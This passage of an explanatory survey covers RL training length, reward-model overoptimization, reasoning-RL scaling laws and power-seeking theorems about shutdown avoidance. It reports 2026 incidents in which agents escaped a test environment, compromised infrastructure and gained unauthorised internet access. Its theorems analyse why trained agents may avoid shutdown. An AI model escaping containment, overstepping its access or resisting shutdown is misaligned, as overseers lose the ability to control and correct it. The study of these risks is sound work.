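Training can be slow even if the run samples the right answers. With small natural gradient steps and no penalty, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. It therefore rises very slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for ordinary policy gradient in language models. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-\tfrac13$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the guaranteed minimum time 10 times longer, and the actual time may grow by more. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and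 colleagues show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly later.

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they rank in the right order, which doesn't measure the variance of the scores. A model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be as accurate as one that scores them −1, 0 and 1, but its variance is a million times smaller. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this case, and Razin and colleagues normalised rewards in their experiments for that reason. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model gives common answers nearly equal scores and only rare answers widely different ones. Razin and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate parameter for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate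 one.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one language model tends to produce and nearly equal scores to those of another, so no single reward model is best for training every language model.

In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward with higher variance could work better than training on the true reward. This can only happen because training is finite. With unlimited training, no penalty and no limits on what the network can represent, nothing could beat training on the true reward.

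### When more training makes the answers worse

The reward model's errors give developers a reason to stop training early. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of these errors in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers, then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the large one. As training continued, the learned reward kept rising, but the true reward (the large model's score) rose and then fell.

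With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. The size of the policy made little difference; policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

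The formula for the optimum produces a similar rise and fall if the reward model overrates a rare answer. The example now has a third kind of answer, with a reference probability of one in ten million and a learned score of 1.5. The good answer has a true value of 1 and all the others 0. The table shows natural gradient with $h=0.1$ and no penalty.

| Steps | Matching $b$ | Good answer | Overrated answer | Learned reward | True reward |
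|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 12.9% | 0.02% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 94.3% | 1.4% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 150 | 0.067 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 31.2% | 68.8% | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 1.50 | 0.003 |

The run at 300 steps is much closer to the maximum learned reward than the run at 100 steps, but its answers are almost worthless. In practice, a run that learns from samples would probably never come across an answer this rare. Poor exploration, which keeps a run from finding good answers, can therefore also protect it from some of the reward model's mistakes. It protects less when the policy can reach a mistake gradually, for example by writing longer and longer answers because longer answers scored well in the training data.

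Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward isn't enough to explain why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that with such noise, the true reward keeps rising along with the learned one, but more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true reward rises half as much as the learned one. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

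When they varied the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against distance, much as stopping early would. The equivalence predicts this, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Stopping at the peak is easy if one can measure the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to decide when to stop without measuring it. The paper represents a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward function as a list of the rewards for those actions. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. The angle between two reward functions can then be measured, and it is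 zero if they rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ away from the learned one, and the next update moves the policy at an angle $\varphi$ to the learned reward. The angle between the update and the true reward could then be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. If this is more than 90 degrees, the update might lower the true reward. The run should therefore stop as soon as

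$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

Here $\cos\varphi$ is the learned reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the largest possible rate. For $\theta = 30°$, training should stop once the rate falls below half of the largest possible rate. Until then, no true reward within 30° of the learned reward can have fallen. If the gains per unit of movement shrink steadily during training, stopping there also gives the highest worst-case true reward.

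Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with pairs of true and learned rewards at various angles to each other. They solved each problem at many penalty strengths instead of following a training run. By Müller and Cayci's theorem, the solutions from one of their two methods are the policies that natural gradient would pass through if it started from random behaviour. Without the rule, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

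The rule gives up a lot of reward because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle, and most cases aren't that bad. If the estimate of $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. Using it on a language model would also require approximating the list of action frequencies, which can be noisy and take a lot of computation.

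### Later work on the penalty and the data

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. If the scores have no upper limit, the average of $e^{r(y)/b}$ over reference answers is then infinite for every $b$, and the formula no longer defines an optimal policy. Developers often adjust $b$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't remove the errors.

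Developers can also train without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = b\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + b\log Z$. $Z$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can fit the policy directly to people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

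Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but not a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful distance.

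They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true reward rose almost in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest learned reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for $\log M$ and 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the two larger reward models. All these results come from best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

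## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: runs that end before the curve flattens

A learned reward model makes errors, which limit how long it's worth training against it. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running the model's code on tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. Developers use it to train language models that reason at length before they answer. If the checker makes no mistakes, the best possible policy would answer every problem correctly every time and score 100 per cent.

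A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16, and the checker marks each one 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

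*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO without the KL penalty, in line with reports on several large runs. Without this penalty, the formula for the optimum of the penalised objective doesn't apply, and how far the policy moves depends largely on how long training lasts.

### How long the runs are

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the first openly described reasoning models, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip). Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining computation. They also report that reinforcement-learning computation grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and by a similar amount from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

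ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Many research runs are far shorter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 12- and 14-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and extended two of the runs to 350.

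Step counts are a poor way to compare runs because steps vary in size. Cheng and colleagues used 8,192 answers per step, more than ten times the 768 in a standard run by Khatri and colleagues. GPU-hours aren't much better, because DeepSeek used older and slower chips.

### One right answer and one wrong one

A model with a single weight is enough to show why the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose there is one question with one right and one wrong answer, and the weight $x$ sets the probability of the right one:

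$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The average reward is $p$, and its slope with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$. Gradient steps, if they are very small, move $x$ at this rate. The probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dx}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Early on, the model hardly ever gives the right answer, so there is little success to reinforce. Late in training it hardly ever gives the wrong one, so there is little left to correct. Integrating gives the time needed to get from $p_1$ to $p_2$ as $F(p_2)-F(p_1)$, where

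$$F(p) = \frac{2p-1}{p(1-p)} + 2\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives these times and those for two variants. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ here, and this changes the rate to $(p(1-p))^{3/2}$. Natural policy gradient changes it to $p(1-p)$. The unit of time depends on the step size, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Probability of the right answer | Ordinary gradient | Divided by the standard deviation | Natural gradient |
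|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% to 99% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% to 99.9% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |

None of the three methods reaches 100 per cent in finite time. Under the ordinary gradient, the error rate late in training is close to $1/t$, so halving it requires doubling the length of the run. The score and the behaviour converge to the optimum, but the weight $x$ grows without bound, roughly as the logarithm of $t$.

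Real runs have a further difficulty because they learn from sampled answers. When the model is right 99 per cent of the time, all the answers are correct in 85 per cent of groups of 16, and these groups provide no training signal. Khatri and colleagues discard them. They also permanently remove any problem the model has solved in at least 90 per cent of attempts, so they deliberately stop short of the optimum on easy problems to spend the computation on harder ones.

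### The sigmoid law

A training set contains thousands of problems, each with its own starting probability, so the average score need not follow the curve for one question. Khatri and colleagues measured it. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, most of them with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems, and tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had held out. They fitted the share of correct answers, $R$, as a function of computation $C$:

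$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the score at the start and $A$ is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited computation. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ is the steepness. To make a fraction $f$ of the possible gain, a run needs

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$$

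With a steepness of 1, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes 9 times the midpoint computation, and reaching 99 per cent takes 99 times. The standard run of the final recipe, ScaleRL, had a steepness of 1.92, which lowers these multiples to about 3 and 11.

To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and predicted the rest. The scores closely followed the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, also followed a curve fitted to roughly its first third. In three repeats of the standard run, the fitted asymptote varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. Khatri and colleagues suggest treating differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

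The test on the longest run was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by the end. The second half could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points to the score, so a prediction of almost no change would have been close.

An estimated asymptote also depends on the curve one fits. For the same run, Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, the usual choice for pretraining. Its asymptote was a perfect score when they fitted it to the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the observed scores levelled off near 0.65, so the sigmoid is clearly better here. Earlier work fitted a single exponential, which *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives as a limiting case of a simplified model of GRPO's dynamics.

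### A flat curve at 65 per cent

The longest run ended at most 1.5 percentage points below its asymptote, which is less than the uncertainty in the asymptote. But the asymptote is 35 points below a perfect score, so more training with the same recipe would have closed almost none of the gap between the run's final score and a perfect one.

The asymptote is also below the best this network could do, because it depends on the training recipe. In an early version of the recipe, the chips that generated answers and the chips that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes also raised it, but often slowed progress.

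| Change to the recipe | Asymptote | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout in place of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 to 0.710 | Beats the smaller model with a sixth of its computation |
| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 to 0.645 | Midpoint rises from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours |
| Larger batches, from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Midpoint rises from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours |
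| More precise arithmetic in the last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 to 0.61 | Not always faster |
| Sending new weights to the answer-generating chips at once | Similar | Much faster |
| Dividing rewards by the group's or the batch's standard deviation, or not at all | Similar | Similar |

A short run can therefore pick the wrong recipe. Small batches looked better at first, and large ones overtook them later.

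It's harder to say which choices move the asymptote in general. Khatri and colleagues also started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, and nearly every version had the same asymptote to within 0.02. Changing the loss function had raised the asymptote considerably in the early recipe, but undoing that change in the final one only lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. They also contradict themselves about how the chips exchange weights and answers. In the abstract they list this among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they call it one of the few that shift the asymptote.

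*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) applies the same distinction to other results. A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning can come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in what the test measures, and a single score at one training length isn't enough to tell which.

### Runs too short to have a plateau

Most researchers can't train for 100,000 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond the reach of most runs with limited computation. The alternative they consider is a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points:

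$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

A score can't keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, because it would eventually pass 100 per cent. Over a limited range, though, such a line is almost impossible to tell from a sigmoid. Suppose the sigmoid has a steepness of 1 and the line runs along its middle. While the model goes from 35 to 65 per cent of its possible gain, computation grows by a factor of 3.4 and the line stays within half a percentage point of the curve. If computation then doubles, the curve reaches 79 per cent and the line 83 per cent. At ten times the computation needed to reach the curve's midpoint, the curve is at 91 per cent and the line is at 108 per cent.

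Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two runs, one trained on maths and the other on maths and code. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total computation. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with code began to level off and followed the sigmoid better. Predictions were reliable for maths and for average scores but poor for some coding and planning tests. Khatri and colleagues had tested their law mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, an easier case.

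A straight line fits the maths run, but 350 steps were too few to show whether it had a ceiling. An asymptote fitted to a run this short should therefore carry little weight.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into the same problem with chess. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Chess made it affordable to repeat this for 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with 1,000 to 5,000 steps of the latter. Most runs covered only the part of the curve before the plateau. Only the smallest of the four model sizes, with 20 million parameters, had enough data to fit a sigmoid, so Shen and colleagues used a log-linear law for all of them:

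$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Models with a lower pretraining loss $L$ almost always had a higher score $f(L)$ after the same amount of reinforcement learning (the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount). The slope $g$, which is the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning, increased with the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and, less strongly, with the number of parameters $N$.

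The law gives a reason to end reinforcement learning while the score is still rising, much as compute-optimal pretraining ends while the loss is still falling. Each tenfold increase in computation raises the score by the same amount but takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Beyond some point, more computation would have helped more in pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues extrapolated shares of about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters and 28 per cent at 680 million.

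These shares are several times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent, but tiny chess models are weak evidence of what a large language model needs. The general pattern has a little more support. When Shen and colleagues started reinforcement learning from 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model they had trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement.

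### New abilities, or old ones made more likely

A higher score could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more often does what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate these by giving a model many attempts. Pass@$N$ is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If $q$ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt,

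$$\text{Pass@}N = \text{average of } 1-(1-q)^N$$

Pass@1, the ordinary score, can rise while Pass@1024 falls. Suppose a model solves each problem in a test on 1 per cent of its attempts. Its Pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its Pass@1024 is practically 100 per cent. If training makes it solve 60 per cent of the problems every time and the rest never, both scores become 60 per cent. The model is then far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the other 40 per cent of the problems.

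According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that reinforcement learning improved models' results with few attempts at a problem and worsened them with many, while ProRL found that long training broadened the range of problems a model could solve. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on maths raised Pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding code to the training problems reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024 on a programming test. The BoxNet result came after only 200 steps, so broader coverage doesn't require a run as long as ProRL's.

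Even a rise in Pass@1024 is weak evidence of a new ability. If a problem's chance of success rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its Pass@1024 rises from 1 to 64 per cent, even though the model could already solve it. Cheng and colleagues prove that making existing strategies more or less likely can by itself raise or lower coverage. Problems with a chance of success near $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, affect coverage most.

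A high Pass@1024 can also come from guessing. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which the comparison could change if the reasoning were checked as well as the final answer.

They also compared the strategies the two models used, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. On average, the original model used 3.24 different strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16. In one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. But 16 answers are too few to establish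 that the original model never uses a strategy. A strategy it uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

Chess makes the effects of reinforcement learning easier to examine because one can estimate a model's probability for every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. This helps explain why Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model while Pass@1 kept rising. Uniform sharpening, which means raising every probability to the same power and rescaling, described the changes only moderately well.

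A move with a probability of 4 per cent would turn up in about half of all sets of 16 attempts, so these moves were rare but available. Most of what researchers have measured is therefore consistent with reweighting, though it doesn't rule out new abilities. Shen and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning combined existing skills into new ones, and another with sudden jumps on some problems and outright failure on others.

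The length of the run also matters for reweighting. In the simplified model that Cheng and colleagues analyse, unlimited training with a vanishingly small KL penalty leaves only the strategies that the training problems support best and eliminates all others, including any that another task needs. After any finite run, every strategy still has some probability, so predicting complete forgetting from the limit would be too strong for a model whose training stopped early.

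### Why runs end or pause

Some runs end because training breaks down. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 per cent of answers were running past the length limit. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000. In runs with GSPO, one of the loss functions they tried, performance suddenly collapsed. Restarting from a checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. Other runs may end because there is little reason to continue. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even though the score on held-out training problems was still rising.

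In 2026 OpenAI also interrupted runs for safety reasons. That July, its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence from smaller ones.

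A second pause, lasting 11 days, followed in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

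These pauses were unrelated to how close the models were to a plateau. They also needn't change where a run ends, because engineers can continue from a checkpoint. A decision not to train further would change the endpoint. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models. Neither company had announced a general halt, but Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

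Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on a capability limit and not pass it until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is the loss on predicting a fixed set of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the loss measured at the pretraining stage. A limit on that loss alone would therefore not restrict how far developers extend reinforcement learning.

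## Power-seeking theorems: from optimal policies to partly trained ones

Engineers can pause or end a training run only if the model doesn't prevent it. Several theorems predict that, for most possible goals, an agent would avoid shutdown because staying on gives it more ways to achieve its goal. The earliest theorem discussed here covers only optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Later theorems relax that requirement, which helps show how much the prediction depends on optimality.

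### One shutdown state and three rooms

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of these discounted rewards.

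Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Shutdown and the three rooms give rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order, and the other states give none. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes wherever the reward is 3. Shutdown has that reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so shutting down is optimal in those 6 and avoiding it is optimal in the other 18.

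The same count holds for any four rewards with a single highest value. If shutdown is best under a goal, swapping its reward with that of one room makes that room best instead. With three rooms there are three such swaps, each giving a different goal, so avoiding shutdown is best under three goals for every one under which shutdown is best.

Turner and colleagues prove results like this for any environment with the right symmetries. By "most" reward functions they mean most reorderings of any given one. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

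$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the best expected total that any policy can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

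An agent that cares only about the next step would compare shutdown with the corridor and ignore the rooms behind it, so the prediction holds only for a patient agent. The action that leads to more power also isn't always optimal for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

### Choosers that aren't optimal

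Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, noticed that the swapping argument requires only that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice, not that the agent is optimal. They call a way of choosing retargetable if, for every goal under which it favours shutdown, there are $n$ reorderings of that goal under which it favours staying on. The reordered goals must all be among the goals under consideration, and no two may be the same. Such a way of choosing favours staying on under at least $n$ times as many goals as it does shutdown.

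The table applies this to the 24 goals in the example. It gives the number of goals under which the agent is more likely to shut down than to end up in any of the rooms.

| How the agent chooses | Goals that favour shutdown | Average chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best final state | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Picks a final state at random | 0 of 24 | 25% |
| Picks a state with reward $r$ in proportion to $e^r$ | 6 of 24 | 25% |
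| Shuts down from habit 40% of the time, otherwise picks the best | 6 of 24 | 55% |
| Shuts down from habit 60% of the time, otherwise picks the best | 24 of 24 | 70% |
| Always shuts down | 24 of 24 | 100% |

The agent that picks states with probability proportional to $e^r$ makes many mistakes. Even when shutdown has the highest reward, it shuts down only 64 per cent of the time. But its mistakes depend only on the rewards, so it treats shutdown like any other state, and its average chance of shutdown is still one in four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every agent that decides only by the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. The agent that always shuts down, which they call stubborn, isn't retargetable, because changing its goal doesn't change what it does.

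I added the two agents with a habit, and the 40 per cent one shows that a claim about "most" goals can be weak. This agent passes the test because 18 of the 24 goals favour staying on, but averaged over all the goals it shuts down more often than not. The theorem counts the goals that make staying on more likely, but doesn't measure how much more likely they make it.

What the agent chooses between also matters. Turner and Tadepalli point out that picking a final state at random is different from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that acts at random in the example shuts down half the time, because it has only two actions at the start. They also imagine a game in which the player dies unless it takes one particular action out of five. Most goals lead to death if changing the goal redirects the agent's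 immediate action, but most lead to survival if it redirects where the agent ends up. The prediction of survival therefore applies only to an agent that can steer toward distant outcomes.

### How much training is enough

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a training method tends toward power-seeking in the limit, then under mild conditions it already does so after some finite number of steps. This is easy to see for a single goal and its reorderings if no choice is an exact tie in the limit. Under each reordering, the agent's preference eventually matches its preference in the limit, and there are finitely many reorderings, so some number of steps is enough for all of them. But near-ties take longer to settle, so there may be no single number of steps that is enough for every goal.

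The amount of training required also depends on the agent's starting policy. Suppose the agent starts from a reference policy that shuts down 99 per cent of the time and goes to each of the three rooms a third of 1 per cent of the time. It is trained by natural policy gradient without a penalty, again with a step size of 0.1, and with a reward of 1 on one final state and 0 on the others. For the first 56 steps, the agent favours shutdown wherever the reward is. From step 57 on, it favours staying on for three of the four possible locations of the reward. A run that stopped at step 50 would therefore not show the power-seeking predicted from the optimum.

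This calculation assumes that training covers every outcome. When an agent learns from sampled experience, its exploration limits how much a new goal can change its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. An agent that always chose the best final screen would leave the first room under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside it than inside. But DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't learn to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward can't redirect it.

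They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with a fixed positive reward for each item collected. If the agent stays in the first room, it must value the key there more than the sword outside. Swapping the two rewards would send it out for the sword. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still. Most of this argument is informal, and they didn't train agents to check it. But they prove a result for a simpler learner, which tries five actions over a fixed number of trials and then takes the one that seems best. For any one of the five actions, at least four times as many reward assignments favour the other four together as favour that action.

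Poor exploration can also change which states give an agent power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, where it can easily reach two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of an enormous number, so the agent never finds them. This agent therefore has more power on the left, although an optimal agent would have more on the right. Their revised definition of power uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal policy. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach three final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

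### Goals that fit the training behaviour

In all these results the goal is given. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study agents that learn their goal in training. They represent the learned goal as a reward function over states, which may differ from the reward the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every such function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

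In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward during training for reaching a coin at the end of each level. That reward is compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The agent then faces a choice in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. Unlike in the earlier example, the shutdown state pays its reward only once. A recurrent state, by contrast, is one that the agent can keep returning to, such as a room it can stay in. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to the room, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal, then

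$$r_{\text{shutdown}} \;\ge\; V\,r_{\text{room}}$$

If $V$ is above 1 and no reward is negative, shutdown must have a higher reward than the room. Swapping the two rewards gives the room the higher one, which the agent collects repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training behaviour as well as the old one. Ignoring ties, with $n$ such recurrent states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

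In the example with three rooms, $V = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ exceeds one half, so the share is at least three-quarters. It can be much higher. If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $V = 9$, and if the final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, shutdown is not optimal under any of the 24 ways to assign them. Even when shutdown has the reward of 4, a room with a reward of 3 is worth nearly seven times as much.

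The assumption that rewards aren't negative matters just as much. With rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4, all 24 orders favour shutdown, because receiving −4 once is better than receiving −1 nine times. The sign makes no difference in the version by Turner and colleagues, because the agent keeps receiving reward in the shutdown state too.

### What mistakes in training do to the set

This theorem requires the agent's behaviour in training to be optimal for the goal it learned, though not for the training reward. A partly trained agent makes mistakes, and the definition counts each one as a preference.

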